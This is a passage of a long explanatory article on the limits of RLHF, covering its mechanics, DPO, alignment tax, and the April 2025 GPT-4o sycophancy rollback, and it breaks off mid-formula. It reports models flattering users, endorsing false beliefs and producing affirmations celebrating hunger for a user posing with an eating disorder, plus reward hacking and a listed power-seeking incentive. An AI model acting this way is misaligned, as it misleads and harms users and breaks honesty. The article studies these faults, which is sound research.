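# The limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the evidence for its proposed alternatives

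## How RLHF works, and what rigidity and forgetting mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's preferences. People compare the model's answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then applied it to summarising text. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, and late that year released ChatGPT, which made the method famous.

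RLHF suits goals that are hard to specify but easy to judge. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Critics say that relying on this judgement causes three problems: people approve of wrong answers, so models learn to win approval at the expense of accuracy; a limited set of raters supplies the values for users in every culture; and the training makes models worse at some things they could do before. Proposed remedies range from using more varied raters to adding a separate component that reviews a model's output without changing the model. Whether a remedy can work depends on where in the process the problem arises.

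### One prompt through the three stages

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answered in two sentences. This further training is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it.

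Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic RLHF recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. One of their sample prompts was "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes a good answer to a prompt, and the model is trained to reproduce it token by token. The answer might be five numbered suggestions with a sentence of advice under each. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. After training, the model answers the career question with a list of five because its examples had that format, but imitation doesn't teach it which of two lists is better.

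Labelers supply that by comparing answers. The SFT model writes several answers to the prompt, and a labeler ranks them; InstructGPT's labelers saw between four and nine at a time. Suppose answer a proposes concrete steps, such as asking for a different project, and answer b says to stay positive in five different ways. The labeler ranks a above b. Rankings like this one, for 33,000 prompts, train the reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that starts as an SFT model but outputs a single score instead of predicting the next token.

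The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt) receives the career question, writes an answer and gets one score from the reward model for the whole answer. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. If the reward model overrates upbeat lists, the policy will therefore drift towards them until somebody collects new human comparisons.

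RLHF worked by the measure OpenAI chose, which was labelers' preferences. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What the training optimises

The reward model rests on an old statistical account of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers a to b depends on the gap:

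P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If a scores one point higher, its chance is 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the career prompt would change nothing. The same r is also used for everyone, so people who are each undecided can produce the same scores as people split into two firm camps.

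Reinforcement learning then maximises

average r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from that of π_ref. It is the average of log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) over answers the policy generates. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

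This objective has an exact solution:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β)

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the SFT model gives the concrete list and the pep talk equally often, and the concrete list scores one point more. At β = 1, the best policy gives the concrete list 73 percent of the time, which is exactly the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the example shows how a mild majority preference can become a near-uniform habit even when every labeler is honest and training works as intended. An answer that the SFT model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

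Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues' title names, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solve the formula above for the reward and it becomes r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z, where Z is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and there Z cancels:

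P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b) / π_ref(b)))

The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded pairs. For the career prompt, each update raises the probability of the concrete list relative to the pep talk, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round. The model writes no answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO-based RLHF. The equivalence holds for the ideal optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but with finite data the two methods can produce different policies, and Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to do better despite their added complexity. DPO does less to address the critics' complaints than one might hope, because it removes a network but still trains the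 policy on the same choices, including any bias in them.

### Where human preferences still count in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention given to post-training. By 2026 it is used alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A program can't check answers to prompts like the career question, but developers have found cheaper substitutes for a human rater. A language model can choose between two answers, sometimes using written principles, or score an answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria whose scores add up to a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that rubrics have the drawback of depending strongly on the quality of the judge.

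Lambert estimates that one human preference costs roughly a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have much noise and little bias, and the reverse is true of AI data. However, preferences from a narrow pool of raters can represent that pool's tastes without bias and still be a badly biased measure of everyone else's.

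Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full training recipes, so the detail comes from firms that do, such as NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, followed by RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combine an NVIDIA preference set, votes from Arena (a public site where people compare anonymous models) and synthetic safety examples. The reward model is a large language model trained on preferences, which compares every pair of answers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), RLHF is the main method for training a separate "alignment teacher". The data include newly collected preferences, and the scores from several rubrics are averaged into the reward.

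Human choices thus still shape models, but at a late stage of training and often through a judge trained on them. Lambert says that companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage, although no study has worked out the best balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. Preferences are now used mostly for open-ended tasks, which involve taste, tact and values. The complaints about approval and culture apply to these same tasks.

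### The 2023 inventory of faults

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) listed 23 problems with RLHF and sorted them by where each arises. They called a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. By their account, little public work of this kind existed at the time. RLHF was then the main way of preparing a chatbot for release, and the models under discussion were GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

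| Where the fault arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, prejudiced or malicious evaluators; careless mistakes; evaluators who see only part of the situation; a biased choice of examples | People judge hard tasks badly; misleading answers win approval; good data cost more; richer feedback takes more effort |
| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | A reward function fits one person's values poorly and a whole society's worse; it can generalise wrongly from correct labels; the policy exploits its errors |
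| Policy | Unstable training; deliberate attacks; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in the answers | Failures in unfamiliar situations; an incentive to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Each shifts the other's data; overfitting between rounds of feedback | None listed |

The complaint about approval belongs mostly in the right-hand column. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. They also give an example in which actions of type A are always worth 1 and actions of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognise B's value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise record zero. Comparisons record which action wins but not by how much, so A wins 60 percent of them even though B's recorded values average 4.

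"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls its division between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and several of its own placements marginal. It lists the problem of using one reward function for a diverse society as a fundamental limit of RLHF, but explains in an appendix that this is really a limit of AI alignment in general. An alternative to RLHF can therefore have the same problem, because somebody still has to decide whose judgement the AI judge imitates, or who writes the principles.

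### Three meanings of cultural rigidity

A critic who calls a model culturally rigid may mean any of three faults, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Cultural skew means that a model's answers lie closer to the views of some populations than of others. Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They leave the cause open but note that OpenAI selected its labelers partly for agreement with its researchers. Roughly half of those labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, so the bias is hard to explain as American labelers passing on American opinions. However, more than 96 percent of the InstructGPT data were in English, and OpenAI wrote the labelers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. A second set of labelers,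 who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. But they came from the same vendors, so their preferences are weak evidence about those of the public at large.

A model has a narrow range when its answers vary less than the views of the people it serves. The 2023 inventory also cites a finding that models trained with RLHF expressed a narrow distribution of political views. The exponential in the optimum is one plausible mechanism. But narrowness is not always a fault. Casper and colleagues observe that a model that is 90 percent sure the answer is yes does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once.

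The remaining fault is unresponsiveness to context, which means that the model's answer stays the same when the user states a cultural setting that should change it. For example, a visitor says she is in a Tokyo restaurant and asks how much to tip, and the model answers that 20 percent is customary. An unchanged answer would have been fine if she had asked for the boiling point of water, because the cultural setting doesn't affect it.

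A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that always gave the world's average opinion would have little skew but no range. A model that reproduced the full spread of American opinion would have plenty of range measured against Americans but a heavy skew measured against the world, and either model could still get the tip right.

### Forgetting, and forgetting since when

The 2023 inventory has no heading for lost abilities. The nearest entry, on the loss of variety, mentions OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

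Forgetting is a drop in a measured ability relative to a specified earlier version, or checkpoint, of the same model. The choice of checkpoint can determine whether the ability appears to have fallen or risen. Suppose a pretrained model scores 70 on a reading test, then 62 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 65 after reinforcement learning. The final model has lost five points relative to the pretrained model but gained three relative to the SFT model. Blaming reinforcement learning for the five-point loss would be a mistake, because SFT lowered the score by eight points and reinforcement learning raised it by three.

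The alignment tax is the forgetting that comes with alignment training. Ouyang and colleagues used the phrase for InstructGPT's losses on public test sets, which they measured relative to GPT-3. For their main preference ratings, they used the SFT model as the baseline. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but a reader who combines the two results is mixing baselines. The KL penalty normally ties the policy to the SFT model, so it doesn't protect against losses that SFT has already caused. A model can therefore stay very close to the SFT model and still perform well below the pretrained model.

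Recent training recipes make forgetting harder to identify. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, RLHF follows two other rounds of reinforcement learning, so its effect on an ability is the change from the checkpoint just before it. A comparison with the pretrained model would also include the effects of the earlier training. Lambert reports that several developers now also train a number of specialist models and then teach a single student model to imitate them all. To test whether the student has forgotten any mathematics, one must compare its score with its own score before this training, rather than with that of the mathematics specialist, whose ability it never had.

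## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks approval in ways its developers don't want, for instance by endorsing a mistake because the user made it. OpenAI's two published accounts of the episode are a rare public description of a reward signal going wrong in a product with 500 million weekly users.

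### What the update changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI said it had meant the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the training.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, some for whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others for whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the finished model behaves. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means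 that something went wrong.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction two points above an agreeable answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer three points higher. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal 10 percent, the correction scores 1.5 points higher overall. If the weights are equal, it scores half a point lower. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, found it interesting that OpenAI had not used a thumbs-based reward before, and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

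The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Little in that sentence is factually wrong, so a test of accuracy alone could miss this kind of sycophancy.

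### The warning before release, and the withdrawal

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who talk to each candidate model at length said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It launched the model after giving the users' approval more weight than the experts' doubts, and now calls that the wrong decision.

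The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward also used thumbs ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up would probably do well on a test that counts them.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

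### From a slight preference to a habit

Eighteen months before the update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had already found sycophancy in tests of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

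The researchers looked for a cause in the human choices by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the human had preferred. It was right 71.3 percent of the time on pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percent. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

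Later work also finds only a slight average preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more validating of two answers with how often they preferred the less validating one. The more validating answer led by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Only some people prefer flattery, then, and only on some subjects, and the way the developer collects the choices seems to matter a good deal.

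A reward model trained on such choices learns the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and had the reward model used for Claude 2 score replies to them. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained the error, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the one that a similar reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

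Optimisation then shifts the model towards whichever answers the reward model scores higher, and stronger optimisation shifts it further. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this from the exponential formula for the best policy. Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. With the penalty β at 1, the best policy endorses the belief 40 percent of the time. Lowering β to 0.5, which strengthens optimisation, raises the rate to 65 percent. If corrections score one point higher instead, the rate at β = 0.5 falls to 3 percent.

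Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and compared their average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They also tried best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

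This helps explain a mixed result in the older study by Sharma and colleagues. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning with the same reward model increased some kinds. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning started, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to this bias because users are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The large gap in Chatbot Arena, where people also vote on answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

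### Optimising past the peak

Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A related idea is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which pushing the learned reward higher lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the score that the gold model gave the policy. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

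Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and a and b for constants fitted to the data. The gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

On the best-of-N curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In this set-up, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the start, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found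 that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgement as the measure of quality.

The GPT-4o case is an imperfect example of this curve. The gold judge was itself trained on labelers' choices, so the experiment measures how far a learned reward drifts from approval. In the A/B test, users did approve of the update. The problem was at least partly that they approved of responses that weren't good for them, and a bigger reward model trained on more clicks could simply get better at predicting those clicks. OpenAI's accounts contain no reward curves, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the update also went past a peak of the kind Gao and colleagues found.

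### What the case can support

The case is good evidence of a fault in a feedback signal. It is weaker evidence against RLHF as a whole, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train the version it restored, and the company describes that version's behaviour as more balanced. It is also unclear from the accounts how much of the fault came from the thumbs data. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the thumbs reward, and it reports no such run. It says that each change may have contributed, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

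Any alternative to RLHF that still learns from human approval remains prone to sycophancy. This includes DPO and any separate oversight component trained on users' ratings, whatever its designers claim about reward hacking. A more varied pool of raters helps only if the added raters favor agreement less in the cases that matter.

Replacing the human judge with an AI is a more serious proposal, and Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for it. But an AI judge's criteria can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised a value had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that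 suppressed it. That is a modest effect for values chosen because they were likely to cause the problem. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

A narrower fix keeps human feedback but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they have not trained a model with it. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a user only implies a belief, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. The penalty also does not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training.

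### The remedies, and where sycophancy stands

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and try an opt-in trial phase before some launches. In training, it said it would explicitly steer models away from sycophancy and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, though probably a better one than a click straight after the answer.

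Some of this appears in later releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* includes a sycophancy evaluation, and *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results, in which the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance, which was not part of the release process at the time of the GPT-4o update. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, and they compare two different models, so they can't show which remedy worked. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may teach models a subtler kind.

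Models still showed plenty of sycophancy in independent tests from 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight current models over ten-turn conversations. The models failed between 26.2 and 64.4 percent of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent. The researchers designed the scenarios to be hard, so these rates are a poor guide to how often everyday users encounter sycophancy. A single-question test would have missed 94 percent of the failures, which came after the model's first reply. Progress between generations is also uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini.

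A system prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures to 3.1 percent. It also made the model colder, raising its failures to acknowledge what users had shared about themselves from 0.9 to 15.5 percent of the scenarios designed to test that. A prompt asking for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2 percent without the added coldness, although Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it on their own scoring rules. They do not consider any fix at the training stage established yet.

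One of OpenAI's 2025 remedies, more personalisation, may increase sycophancy. The company promised to let users adjust the model's default personality, since no single default can suit everyone. Choosing a personality is different from giving the model a profile of the user, but products may well do both. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

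## Capabilities lost in InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA-3B

Training on approval can make a model more sycophantic, and it can also take abilities away. OpenAI reported some of these losses when it introduced InstructGPT. It worried that if alignment made models worse at useful tasks, people would have a reason to use unaligned ones. Researchers have since measured similar losses in open models and tried many ways to limit them. One of the simplest, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, has worked surprisingly well.

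### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks as well as on customers' prompts. SQuAD v2 consists of questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP also has questions about passages, but answering them requires some counting or comparing, such as working out from census figures which age group had the second most people. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. Another test has 1,500 French sentences to translate into English.

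The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt includes a few worked examples. "PPO" is RLHF as described so far, and "PPO-ptx" is OpenAI's modified version.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
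| RTE, does one text imply another? (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Compared with GPT-3, the PPO model lost 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation, 7 on DROP and 3 on HellaSwag, but it gained 10 on RTE.

Some of the loss may come from how the model words its answers, so a lower benchmark score doesn't always mean that the model can no longer do the task. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer and penalises extra ones. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", three of its seven words match and a plain word count gives it 60 out of 100, although the answer is right. With worked examples in the prompt, every fall of more than five points came on a test where the model writes its own answer. On the three multiple-choice tests, where the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options, the PPO model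 fell by 3 points, stayed level and rose by 10. Three tests are too few to show that wording explains the difference, and a wordy style can't easily explain a translation score that falls by a third.

Scores fell at different stages on different tests. On HellaSwag, the SFT model lost five points, and the PPO model scored slightly higher than the SFT model. On SQuAD, most of the loss came with PPO. On DROP with no worked examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 with SFT and by only another 2.7 points with PPO.

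Even these subtractions are approximate. OpenAI trained the table's SFT models on its demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data), but started PPO from models trained for two epochs with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which later studies found causes less forgetting than imitation.

### Mixing old text into the training

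OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the model on the kind of text it had learned from in the first place. PPO-ptx adds a term to the RLHF objective:

average r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · average log π(pretraining text)

The new term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to passages from the pretraining data. If RLHF halves the probability of a French sentence, its log probability falls by 0.69, and the policy can increase its objective by restoring the probability. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight relative to the reward. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 for all three model sizes and named the PPO-ptx models InstructGPT.

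With worked examples in the prompt, the mixture recovered the whole loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and it raised the model's score above GPT-3's on HellaSwag. Without the examples, the largest model recovered only 2 of the 14 points it had lost on DROP, and the two smaller models recovered essentially nothing on DROP or SQuAD.

Labelers liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones, but the mixture doubled the training time and reduced PPO's gain in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3's answers were both true and informative 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for PPO and 69 percent for PPO-ptx. The mixture also didn't prevent forgetting during longer training. When OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP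 and SQuAD began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, strengthening the KL penalty that RLHF already includes. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence from GPT-3 itself, so that the penalty would also resist losses from SFT. Even when they raised β to 2, a hundred times its default, the scores on DROP and SQuAD didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. They concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the answers the policy writes during training, which responded to customers' prompts, nearly all in English. The weights can change in ways that hardly affect those answers but badly harm French translation.

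Customers may not have noticed these losses much. OpenAI found that classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of customers' use of its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Researchers use benchmarks for classification and question answering partly because they are easier to score.

### The OpenLLaMA experiment

GPT-3's weights and training data are private, so outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's experiment. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters and public pretraining data. They first tuned it to follow instructions by training it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used the resulting model, θ0, as their baseline. They then applied RLHF with Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness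 to get a final model, θ. They defined the alignment tax as the drop in benchmark scores from θ0 to θ.

Their main method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own best-of-N answers. In each round, the current model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The next round started from the fine-tuned model. The full run had ten rounds.

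Four multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA) measured what Lin and colleagues call common-sense question answering. SQuAD and DROP measured reading comprehension, and a French-to-English test measured translation. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers published these results as graphs rather than tables of scores.

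Because common-sense scores rose early, a comparison of methods can depend on when training stops and which abilities are tested. After a few rounds, the same model would have shown an alignment bonus on common sense and an alignment tax on translation.

### Comparing remedies on a trade-off curve

Almost anything that weakens training will reduce forgetting. A model that receives no RLHF forgets nothing, but it also does not improve. Less forgetting is therefore not evidence of a better method unless the loss in reward is also known.

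Lin and colleagues compared remedies for lost capabilities by plotting reward against a benchmark score. Each remedy has a setting that controls its strength, and trying several settings traces out a curve. In an invented example, RLHF raises the reward from 2 to 5 and lowers a translation score from 30 to 24. One remedy reaches a reward of 4 with a translation score of 26, and another reaches the same reward with a score of 28. The second is better at that level of reward, though the order might reverse at a reward of 3. The best trade-offs form the Pareto front, the set of points where no other tested option does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Researchers could use the same kind of curve to judge alternatives to RLHF.

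For the main comparison, Lin and colleagues ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off and saved the winning answers. They then returned to θ0 and trained it on those answers with each remedy that alters training. Using the same data for these remedies made the comparison fairer. It also made this stage a form of imitation, since the model learned from a fixed set of answers.

Early stopping was the simplest remedy. The researchers kept the model as it stood after two, four, six or eight of the ten rounds, accepting a lower reward in return for less forgetting.

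Weight penalties discourage changes that move the model's weights away from θ0. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, which tends to leave many weights exactly unchanged. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, so it discourages a few large changes more than many small ones. Neither penalty depends on what a weight does, so a small change to an important weight can do damage while adding little to the penalty.

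Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how training can change a model's weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, ordinary training can change all million weights independently. LoRA at rank 16 represents the change as the product of two thin matrices with 32,000 numbers in total. The rank needed depended on which parts of each layer LoRA covered. When Lin and colleagues applied it only to the MLP blocks, which process one token at a time, they needed rank 512 for a reasonable reward. When they also applied it to the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, rank 16 worked well.

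Knowledge distillation instead applies the penalty to the model's outputs. The penalty is the squared difference between the new model's predictions and those of the older model θ0, which serves as the teacher.

Model averaging combines the weights of the two finished models without changing how they are trained. Lin and colleagues also tried a version that keeps a moving average of the weights during training.

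All of these methods reduced the tax but gave up some reward. Averaging the two finished models had a better trade-off curve than nearly every other method. It also beat the KL penalty in a separate test with PPO, where a larger penalty only partly reduced forgetting. That partial reduction agrees with OpenAI's experience, although the test covered a narrow range of penalties, from 0.05 to 0.2. With penalties below 0.05, PPO training tended to collapse, and the model began refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished.

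### How averaging works

The averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ0 + αθ

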